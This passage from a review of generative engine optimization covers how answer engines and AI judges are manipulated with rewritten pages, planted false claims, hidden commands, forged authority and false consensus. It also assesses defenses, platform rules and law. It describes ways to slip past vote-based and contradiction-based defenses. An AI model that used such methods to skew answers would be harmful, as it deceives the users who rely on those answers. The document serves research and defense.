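The other part is a list of rules in the main model's prompt. A language model wrote the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or ignored too many honest pages. Building the whole defense took 36 examples. The table shows averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the number of honest pages cited with the number cited when none of the ten pages had been rewritten.

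| Defense | Answers citing the rewritten page | Honest citations kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The share of honest citations kept averaged 94.1%, but it varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 105.3%, meaning it cited more honest pages than it had without an attack. GPT-5.5 kept 86.7%, slightly less than with no defense. The rules seem to cause that loss. GPT-5.5 kept 98.8% of honest citations with the reranker alone but only 78.0% with the rules alone, while citing the rewritten page in a similar share of answers (10.1% and 10.4%, respectively).

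Answer quality hardly changed on average. GPT-5.5, the judge, rated about a quarter of the defended answers worse than answers based on the original pages and about a quarter better. The only statistically clear decline was a small one in GPT-5.5's own answers.

However, "honest" here means only that the researchers had not rewritten the page. A legitimate publisher might use several of the seven methods, including AutoGEO and the original GEO rewrites. Without a defense, the rewritten pages reached the top five in 56% of tests, barely more often than a randomly chosen page would (50%). Cutting their citations to 6% therefore goes beyond cancelling the benefit of rewriting and nearly excludes pages whose facts haven't changed. An antivirus maker that used such a tool to state its true prices more clearly could lose most of its citations.

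C-GEO Guard treats the same kind of page as harmless unless it contains a false claim. This fits much better with Martinez's tests for acceptable changes, which depend on whether a page is truthful and open about its purpose, not on whether software edited it.

GEO Defender also protected against four rewriting methods that were not in its training data, though its performance varied more on two of them. None of the seven methods tested was designed to evade it. GEO Defender's code is public, so an attacker could use it to test new rewrites until one evaded detection.

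### Warning or training the model

An operator can also prompt the model to be careful. In their SearchGEO test, Chen and colleagues added a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organization. The prompt ranked kinds of evidence in five tiers and instructed the model to check whether websites were authentic, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything it retrieved as potentially hostile. The researchers separately tested the default setup of OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant. The table shows how often models recommended the invented product.

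| Model | No defense | Warning prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning cut the attack success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. It stopped almost two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on MiniMax, but only about a fifth of those on Gemini. One likely weakness is the demand for two or three independent sources, since an attacker using false consensus supplies three pages that look independent.

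OpenClaw's setup helped protect two models but made Gemini more vulnerable. The average attack success rate against Gemini rose by only 2.7 points, but the rate for attacks using forged authority rose by 31.8 points, from about 27% to 59%. The researchers didn't find out which part of the setup caused this. Operators can't assume that a setup that protects one model will protect another.

Warnings can also make models cite good evidence less often. Li and colleagues tested a prompt instructing models to prefer corroborated claims and not to cite a page just because it was polished. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 cited the rewritten page in 36.4% of answers, down from 45.5%, but the share of honest citations it kept also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%.

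Training a model to separate instructions from data is a more lasting defense. Developers can give the model examples in which a retrieved page contains a command, then reward it for continuing with the user's task. Chen and colleagues credit this kind of safety training for models' ability to refuse hidden commands, and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted even the persistent attacker in Caville and colleagues' experiment. The training doesn't help against false claims, because they contain no commands for the model to refuse.

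### Checking the finished answer

A last check can compare the answer with what the system would normally write. Zhang and colleagues compared each report that named their invented products with a clean report on the same question. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the pairs written by Co-STORM averaged 0.857. Pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.723, so the manipulated reports didn't stand out.

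This result comes partly from the choice of comparison, because two answers to the same question should be more alike than answers to different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But the difficulty would remain, since adding one product name barely changes a long report. A system in normal use also has no clean copy to compare with. Looking up each recommended product separately might work better, but the researchers didn't test that.

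NeMo's self-check prompts the model to judge whether the retrieved passages support its draft. A planted claim passes this check easily because the planted page does support it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the self-check blocked 8 answers based on pages with false claims and 12 based on unaltered pages. On Llama 4, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.4% but also rejected 98.4% of the answers based on unaltered pages, which left the system useless.

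### Outvoting the bad pages

Most of these defenses try to recognize manipulation, but RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues developed, limits how much any one page can influence the answer. The model answers the question separately from each passage, so a command hidden in one passage can't affect its answers from the others. The system then combines the answers.

Suppose an office manager asks which of two antivirus products supports an old version of Windows. The engine retrieves ten honest passages. Eight give product A as the answer, and the other two, which rank near the top, give product B. Each passage that B's maker plants pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top ten.

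| Planted passages | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B |

Here the system tolerates two planted passages, whatever they contain. In general, the leading answer is safe if:

lead among the remaining honest passages > number of planted passages

With two planted passages, A leads 6 to 2 among the honest ones, and that lead of four is larger than the number of planted passages. With three planted passages, A's lead is only three, which isn't enough.

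Votes are harder to count when answers are free-form, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword once per passage and has the model write a final answer using only the common keywords. Another adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate answers.

Xiang and colleagues calculated the worst possible result for each question, so their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defense, the model and the question. On 100 questions about recent news, the keyword version with the small model Mistral 7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, it was certain to answer correctly whatever an attacker put in one of the ten passages. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Quality fell more in longer texts. With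 Mistral, scores for short biographies dropped from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2.

The guarantee shrinks as the number of planted passages grows, and it disappears when five of the ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues assume that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. They consider this realistic because getting many pages into the top results is hard, but the assumption fails in a data void, where few honest pages exist.

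False consensus can defeat the vote even when most pages are honest, because reviewers often disagree about which product is best. Suppose that in seven honest reviews, three products get two votes each and a fourth gets one. If three planted reviews all choose a fifth product, it wins with three votes. RobustRAG counts each page as a separate vote, even when one person published several of them.

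### Adding search rank to the vote

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rankings as a further check. The system also answers from each page separately, then has another model look for contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and writes the final answer from those pages. It breaks ties in favor of the group with higher-ranked pages. Like TrustRank, this gives established pages more influence, on the theory that they are harder to manipulate.

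The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages when an attacker placed a command in the top or bottom one. The biography scores are out of 100.

| System | Questions, no attack | Attack on top page | Attack on bottom page | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 |

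ReliabilityRAG therefore avoids most of RobustRAG's performance loss when there is no attack. It also comes with a proof that, if at most a fifth of the pages are bad, the chance of keeping a bad page becomes very small as the number of pages grows. But the proof requires a very accurate contradiction detector. With eight honest pages and two bad ones, the detector would have to mislabel fewer than about 6% of the pairs of honest pages. The detector that Shen and colleagues used made errors on about 9% of ordinary test examples and 30% of deliberately hard ones. Those tests aren't identical to the task here, but they suggest that the proof may not cover the system in practice.

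The proof also relies on bad pages usually contradicting honest ones. An attacker who knew this could write that a product is "also worth considering", which contradicts none of the honest pages. The three planted reviews in the example above would also get through, because they would form the largest group that agrees. Shen and colleagues' main experiments used standard attacks, not ones written to exploit these gaps.

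*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method, draws several groups of three texts and combines the results. Its standard test retrieves eight texts and poisons 20% of them, rounded down to one. Testing against false consensus would require at least three poisoned texts.

### Checking whether sources are independent

Chen and colleagues argue that systems should check where evidence comes from and whether sources are independent, instead of relying on warnings. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes such a check, in which a model traces each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the main claim. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two different roots, however many websites it cites.

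This should help against a citation chain, because all its pages lead back to one root. In the office manager's earlier calculation, counting three linked reviews as one would reduce her estimate from 75% to 25%. But the pages in a false consensus don't cite one another. If each page describes a different invented test or customer, the check will find three roots.

Other signs can reveal that sources share an origin. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives less weight to sources with the same authors, shared institutions or close citation links. This suits research papers, but a forger can invent unrelated names. Tang and colleagues found the Chinese promotional network through signs that are harder to hide, such as shared headlines and timing. An answer engine that reads a few pages for one question can't detect such patterns unless its operator collects pages across many searches.

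Older methods looked for copying by finding sources that made the same mistakes, which requires knowing which claims are mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows that this reasoning becomes circular if the system uses its current estimate of the truth to identify mistakes and the linked sources are the majority. The system then accepts the linked sources' claim as true and treats the honest sources as wrong. The paper's own method instead looks at where answers came from, or how often sources give the same answers.

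### Protecting AI judges

Some of the same defenses can also protect AI evaluators. Shuffling the order of submissions is easy and works even if everyone knows about it, because submitters can't predict where their items will appear. Li and colleagues did this when they used GPT-5.5 to compare answers, placing the defended answer first in exactly half of the comparisons for each model.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a reworded CV fools each of three judges 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools a majority this often:

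3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If the same CVs fool all three judges, the failure rate stays at 30%. If an applicant improves the wording until it fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent judges would fail 64.8% of the time, more often than a single judge. The rewritten papers that Baumann and colleagues tested got higher scores from all three AI reviewers, so real errors are far from independent.

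An AI judge that reads the same evidence as the agents it reviews is likely to be misled in the same way. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that received the same feed of information. The groups accepted a rumor more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. The paper recommends recording the evidence behind each conclusion so that later agents can recognize repetition.

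People can also audit a sample of verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had two people check 150 of the answers that their AI judge had scored. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the two people was 0.74 and 0.87, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.73. This is good evidence that the judge was reliable on those answers, but nobody had written them to get a high score from the judge. An employer or journal would need to audit real submissions, including some that the model scored highly, and keep doing so as applicants and authors learn what raises their scores.

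## Platform rules, enforcement and law

Platform rules and laws are meant to discourage people from publishing misleading pages by threatening them with lost traffic or a fine, whereas technical defenses deal with such pages after publication.

### What Google's spam policy covers

Until May 2026, Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. The new definition covers any trick for making content prominent, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land dates the change to May 15, and Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints both versions. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, and would probably lose citations in AI answers too.

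Some older rules already fit AI manipulation. The rule against hidden text covers white letters on a white background and text with a font size of zero, both of which can hide instructions to a model. Other rules fit less well because Google still defines the practices they ban by their effect on search rankings. Paying for a link, for example, is spam unless the link carries a tag that marks it as sponsored or tells Google not to count it. But an answer engine can pick up a brand's name from an article with no link. If an antivirus maker pays a blogger to call its product the best without linking to it, the link rule doesn't apply, and Google has to rely on its general definition of spam.

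Lily Ray (2026), a search consultant who helps companies recover from Google penalties, writes in *Prediction* that several companies openly sell mentions and places in "best of" lists to influence AI answers, usually without disclosure.

Google's penalties can also miss the person responsible. In its policy, Google counts spammy forum posts and blog comments as user-generated spam and acknowledges that site owners often don't know about them. If Google demotes a forum because a seller planted posts there, the forum's owner loses traffic, but the seller loses only the posts.

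In October 2026, Google added advice for the owners of such sites to a help guide, but not to its spam policy, according to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026). Google advises services that let users create shareable pages, AI-generated output or web apps to keep those pages out of search by default if users only meant to share them by link. It also advises owners to watch for sudden jumps in the number of public pages and for a few users who create a large share of them. These checks should catch one busy account more easily than a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts, like the one Tang and colleagues mapped in China.

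Ray reports that Google also changed its guidance on page quality earlier that month to describe made-up authors, with AI-generated portraits and false credentials, as a form of deception.

### How much Google enforces

Ray counted four Google spam updates between March and September 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. According to conference notes cited in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), Google attributed the faster pace to the volume of new content and said it uses AI to catch spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We May Use Spam Report Submissions For Manual Actions* reports that Google may also now act on complaints from the public through manual actions, in which a human reviewer decides on the penalty.

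None of this shows how often Google penalizes attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google didn't disclose what its March 2026 update targeted, and it can take months to start enforcing a new rule. PPC Land gives the example of a policy that Google introduced in March 2024 and began enforcing manually that May. Google was still developing automated detection in 2025.

That policy, on site reputation, applies when a site publishes outsiders' pages mainly so that they benefit from the site's established ranking, as when an educational site carries sponsored reviews of payday loans. Since August 30, 2026, Google has not applied its penalties for this to results shown in the European Economic Area (EEA). It may instead rank the outsiders' pages separately from the rest of the site. In *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google says the change followed discussions with the European Commission.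 Google also expresses concern that applying the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that limits the power of large platforms, too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to outside developers on October 17, 2026, it promised that the service would filter out SEO cheating, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了*, a commentary on the announcement, points out that this promise doesn't mean the service can recognize every manipulation.

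### Companies that rank themselves first

"Best of" lists in which companies rank themselves first are especially common in business software. They worked because buyers ask AI systems for "the best" product of some kind, and until recently few pages were written to match that phrase. Ray calls this shortage of pages a content void in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. She found 184 such lists from 146 brands, and most of the growth in their number came in 2025.

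In January 2026, Google traffic began to fall sharply at dozens of sites that used the tactic heavily. Ray examined more than 40 of them. They often had hundreds or thousands of articles calling their own brand the best. Most also used other tactics that Google could treat as spam, such as mass-produced AI text, so their losses don't show that Google was targeting the lists.

Ray also examined how Google's AI Overviews use self-promoting lists. She chose 100 questions about business software and had the AI model Claude collect the overviews for them from three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty of the questions produced an overview. Google cited self-promoting lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) it didn't recommend the company that had published the list. For example, the help-desk company Pylon put itself first in a list that also recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help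 Scout. Google cited the list and recommended the other three companies, but not Pylon.

By October the share had risen to 83%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. As the title states, Google was also citing such lists less often. If both figures cover the same questions and a similar number of answers, the number of lists that earned their publisher both a citation and a recommendation fell to about a third of the spring level:

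(1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.34

Ray believes Google changed how it treats these lists. Google hasn't confirmed this, and Ray has a commercial interest because she sells help with such problems.

The spring figure alone is weak evidence of a change. Suppose 16 antivirus makers each publish a list that ranks their own product first, and an answer recommends five of them. If the engine cites lists regardless of who published them, 11 of every 16 citations (69%) will go to makers that the answer leaves out, even with no penalty for self-promotion. The rise to 83% is better evidence, but shorter answers or many new lists from little-known companies could also produce it.

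### Why a citation can come without a recommendation

An answer engine can take names from a list without accepting its order. Suppose it reads these three lists of antivirus products:

| Publisher | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | Maker A | Brand X | Brand Y |
| Maker B | Maker B | Brand Y | Brand X |
| Maker C | Maker C | Brand X | Brand Z |

Brand X appears on all three lists and Brand Y on two, while each list's maker appears only on its own list. An engine that recommends the two names that appear most often in its sources will choose X and Y, even if it doesn't recognize self-promotion, and may cite all three lists as support.

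The model's existing knowledge of brands probably adds to the effect, since Chen and Koudas found that a brand's name alone can change a product's ranking. In the categories Ray checked, the recommended brands usually had far more links and mentions elsewhere than companies that Google cited but didn't recommend.

Ray argues that a small company's list can count in favor of its competitors. That is plausible, but the competitors in her examples are famous, and Google might have recommended them anyway. To show that a list backfired, someone would have to compare answers to the same question with and without the list among the engine's sources.

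Other data don't clearly support the claim that Google is targeting these lists. Kevin Indig, who writes the newsletter Growth Memo, compared Google's ordinary results for 2,400 queries in January and August 2026. Lists of all kinds held the top position for about 19–20% of queries in January and 15–16% in August, but Indig couldn't trace the decline to self-promoting lists. Among lists written by vendors, 62% had gained estimated traffic since January, and the median list had gained 38%. These gains may be misleading if his sample contained only lists that still ranked in August, because it would omit those Google had removed. Indig also cites data from the analytics firm Peec AI that show no demotion of self-promoting lists in AI citations, on Google or elsewhere.

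### Fake-review laws and machine readers

Besides losing search traffic, a company can face government fines. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

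Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting a fake review or commissioning someone else to write one. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban.

Neither law specifically addresses text written for AI systems, so whether they cover it depends on how they define a review. A fake customer review on a shopping site falls under both, whether the seller wrote it to persuade a person or a model. Sellers who refund buyers in exchange for five-star ratings therefore gain no legal protection by claiming the ratings were meant for shopping agents.

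The FTC rule's definition of a consumer review covers only reviews on sites that exist at least partly to collect and display them. A staged conversation on a general forum might fall outside that definition. But the rule also bans fake testimonials, which it defines as promotional messages that consumers are likely to take for a real customer's opinion. The forum conversation probably qualifies as one. An imitation review in invisible text probably doesn't, because consumers never see it. The FTC could still argue, under its general power to act against deceptive practices, that the hidden text deceives people through the AI answers it influences. The agency would need evidence linking the text to those answers.

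The UK's definition may cover hidden text more easily. It applies to reviews that falsely claim to reflect someone's genuine experience, and doesn't specify where they must appear. However, the act protects consumers, and an office manager who buys antivirus software for a company isn't one. Separate UK regulations cover misleading advertising to businesses.

The FTC rule bars a company from presenting a website it controls as an independent source of reviews on a category that includes its own products. Lists like those in Ray's study will often comply when they appear on a company's own blog, because visitors can see who published them. But when an answer engine repeats a list's claims, it may reduce the publisher's identity to a small link or omit it, so the answer may not make the publisher's commercial interest clear.

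### China fines GEO companies

Chinese regulators have already acted against companies that sell GEO. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights program exposed the trade in paid AI recommendations, using the invented wristband described earlier. One provider claimed it could place a client's product among the top three results (CGTN, 2026). Regulators and experts then warned of "AI data poisoning" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*).

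In June, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for inventing a rating of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a customer renewal rate of 99%. The regulator in Shenzhen fined a small provider the same amount for fabricating rankings in bulk. IT Home (2026) reports both cases in *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”*.

A fine of 50,000 yuan may hurt a small company, but a large one could treat it as a business expense. The broadcast also did not shrink the promotional network that Tang and colleagues studied. China also has voluntary standards for the industry, which cover visibility measurements, contracts with providers, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek (2026) in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*.

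Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, of a competition-law research center at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that GEO is legal in itself under existing Chinese law, even if a company publishes the same true information many times. Inventing rankings, ratings or expert reviews can break China's laws on advertising and unfair competition. A regulator that brings a false-advertising case doesn't necessarily have to prove that an AI system cited the false claim or that anyone believed it. Chinese regulators therefore avoid a difficulty the FTC may face with text that consumers never see.

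A regulator may also accuse a company of using technical means to disrupt an AI service. IT Home mentions interference with the normal operation of AI search products in its account of the Chaoyang case. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi consider this kind of charge harder to prove, because an engine that cites false information hasn't necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense. They also say one bad answer isn't enough evidence, because AI answers vary. They recommend repeated tests over time, combined with records of what the company published and where.

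The client, the agency and the AI company can all bear some responsibility. A client that orders invented figures, or knowingly lets its agency use them, should usually carry the main responsibility for the resulting promotion. The agency can be liable too, and calling itself a technical service doesn't exempt it. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi argue that the AI company shouldn't automatically be liable for everything it cites, but can't claim to be neutral about matters it controls, such as removing illegal content.

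Their article also describes a case that the law doesn't clearly settle. A company could hire an agency to post many statements that together give a one-sided picture, even though none is plainly false. For example, an antivirus maker might repeat one favorable laboratory result across 50 sites and never mention the tests it lost. A regulator would have to judge whether the whole campaign was misleading, and would need good evidence that it influenced what AI systems recommend.

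### The case for labeling answers

Some researchers want rules for AI answers as well as for the pages they draw on. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, ICML 2026) argue that GEO hides commercial influence in a way that ordinary advertising doesn't. US consumer rules require companies to label paid advertisements. But if a company places its message in reviews and reference articles, an answer engine may present it as evidence without a label.

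Researchers have proposed that answer engines show a notice when the sources behind an answer have a commercial connection that could matter to the reader. To avoid false alarms, the engine would rely on clear signs, such as affiliate links, links tagged as sponsored and machine-readable information about who funded a page. It would show the notice only if these signs appeared in sources it had cited or used for the answer. The researchers also want operators to test the wording on users, since a label might make people distrust accurate information.

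Most of these signs depend on publishers' honesty, a weakness in the design that Wen and colleagues don't resolve. If two antivirus makers both pay for reviews and only one tags the links as sponsored, only that maker's reviews trigger a notice. Labeling could then give the other maker an advantage and strengthen the incentive the paper describes to hide payments. Wen and colleagues also want platforms to demote sources that conceal commercial influence, but platforms have to detect the concealment first.

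Their other main concern is that a few answer engines have too much influence over what people see. An engine reads only a limited number of sources, so a small change in how it ranks them can make a page appear or disappear for many users at once. Users also can't see which sources the engine left out. The researchers suggest a panel explaining how the engine chose its evidence and an option to see alternative sources. They also want regulators to require a general description of how engines select sources.

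To show how sensitive engines are, they asked seven models 30 questions, each in two wordings with the same meaning. They compared the two sets of cited websites using this measure:

distance = 1 − (websites in both sets / websites in either set)

If each version cites four websites and they share one, the distance is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The average distance was 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.13 for the older GPT-4o.

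But the paper doesn't report how much citations differ when the same question is asked twice in the same words. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's citations change a lot even then, so much of the difference may be ordinary variation. Such variation also makes it harder for any one publisher to control what users see, but an engine's operator can still influence it by changing how the engine selects sources for everyone.

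### Where to draw the line, and who draws it

Critics of answer labels want platforms to fight manipulation directly instead, or to use better filters to keep bad sources from the model. Wen and colleagues reply that much commercially optimized text is accurate and follows the platforms' rules, so filters for false or low-quality text won't reveal who paid for the optimization.

That reply also makes it harder to say what a rule should forbid. Wen and colleagues separate harmless optimizers from malicious ones by whether they keep their claims true and verifiable. That test settles the case of an invented rating, but not that of a manufacturer that publicizes only its best laboratory result. A duty to disclose payment would be easier to enforce than that test or Google's rules about a publisher's purpose, because an investigator can look for a contract or an invoice. However, it wouldn't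 apply to a company that does its own GEO.

The companies writing these rules may also have a conflict of interest, which Wen and colleagues don't discuss. Google sells ads in its search results, so if it makes free publicity harder to get, some companies will buy ads instead, even if Google only meant to protect users. But Google also has a commercial reason to remove manipulation, because it needs people to trust its answers. The change to its site reputation policy in Europe shows that regulators can already limit how Google penalizes publishers.

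Independent audits could check whether an engine treats advertisers and other companies alike. Wen and colleagues estimate that running 10,000 to 30,000 searches costs $50 to $300, depending on the provider. Having GPT-5.4 also write the answers would raise the cost to as much as $975. An auditor would still need the operator to disclose which pages it had excluded and why.
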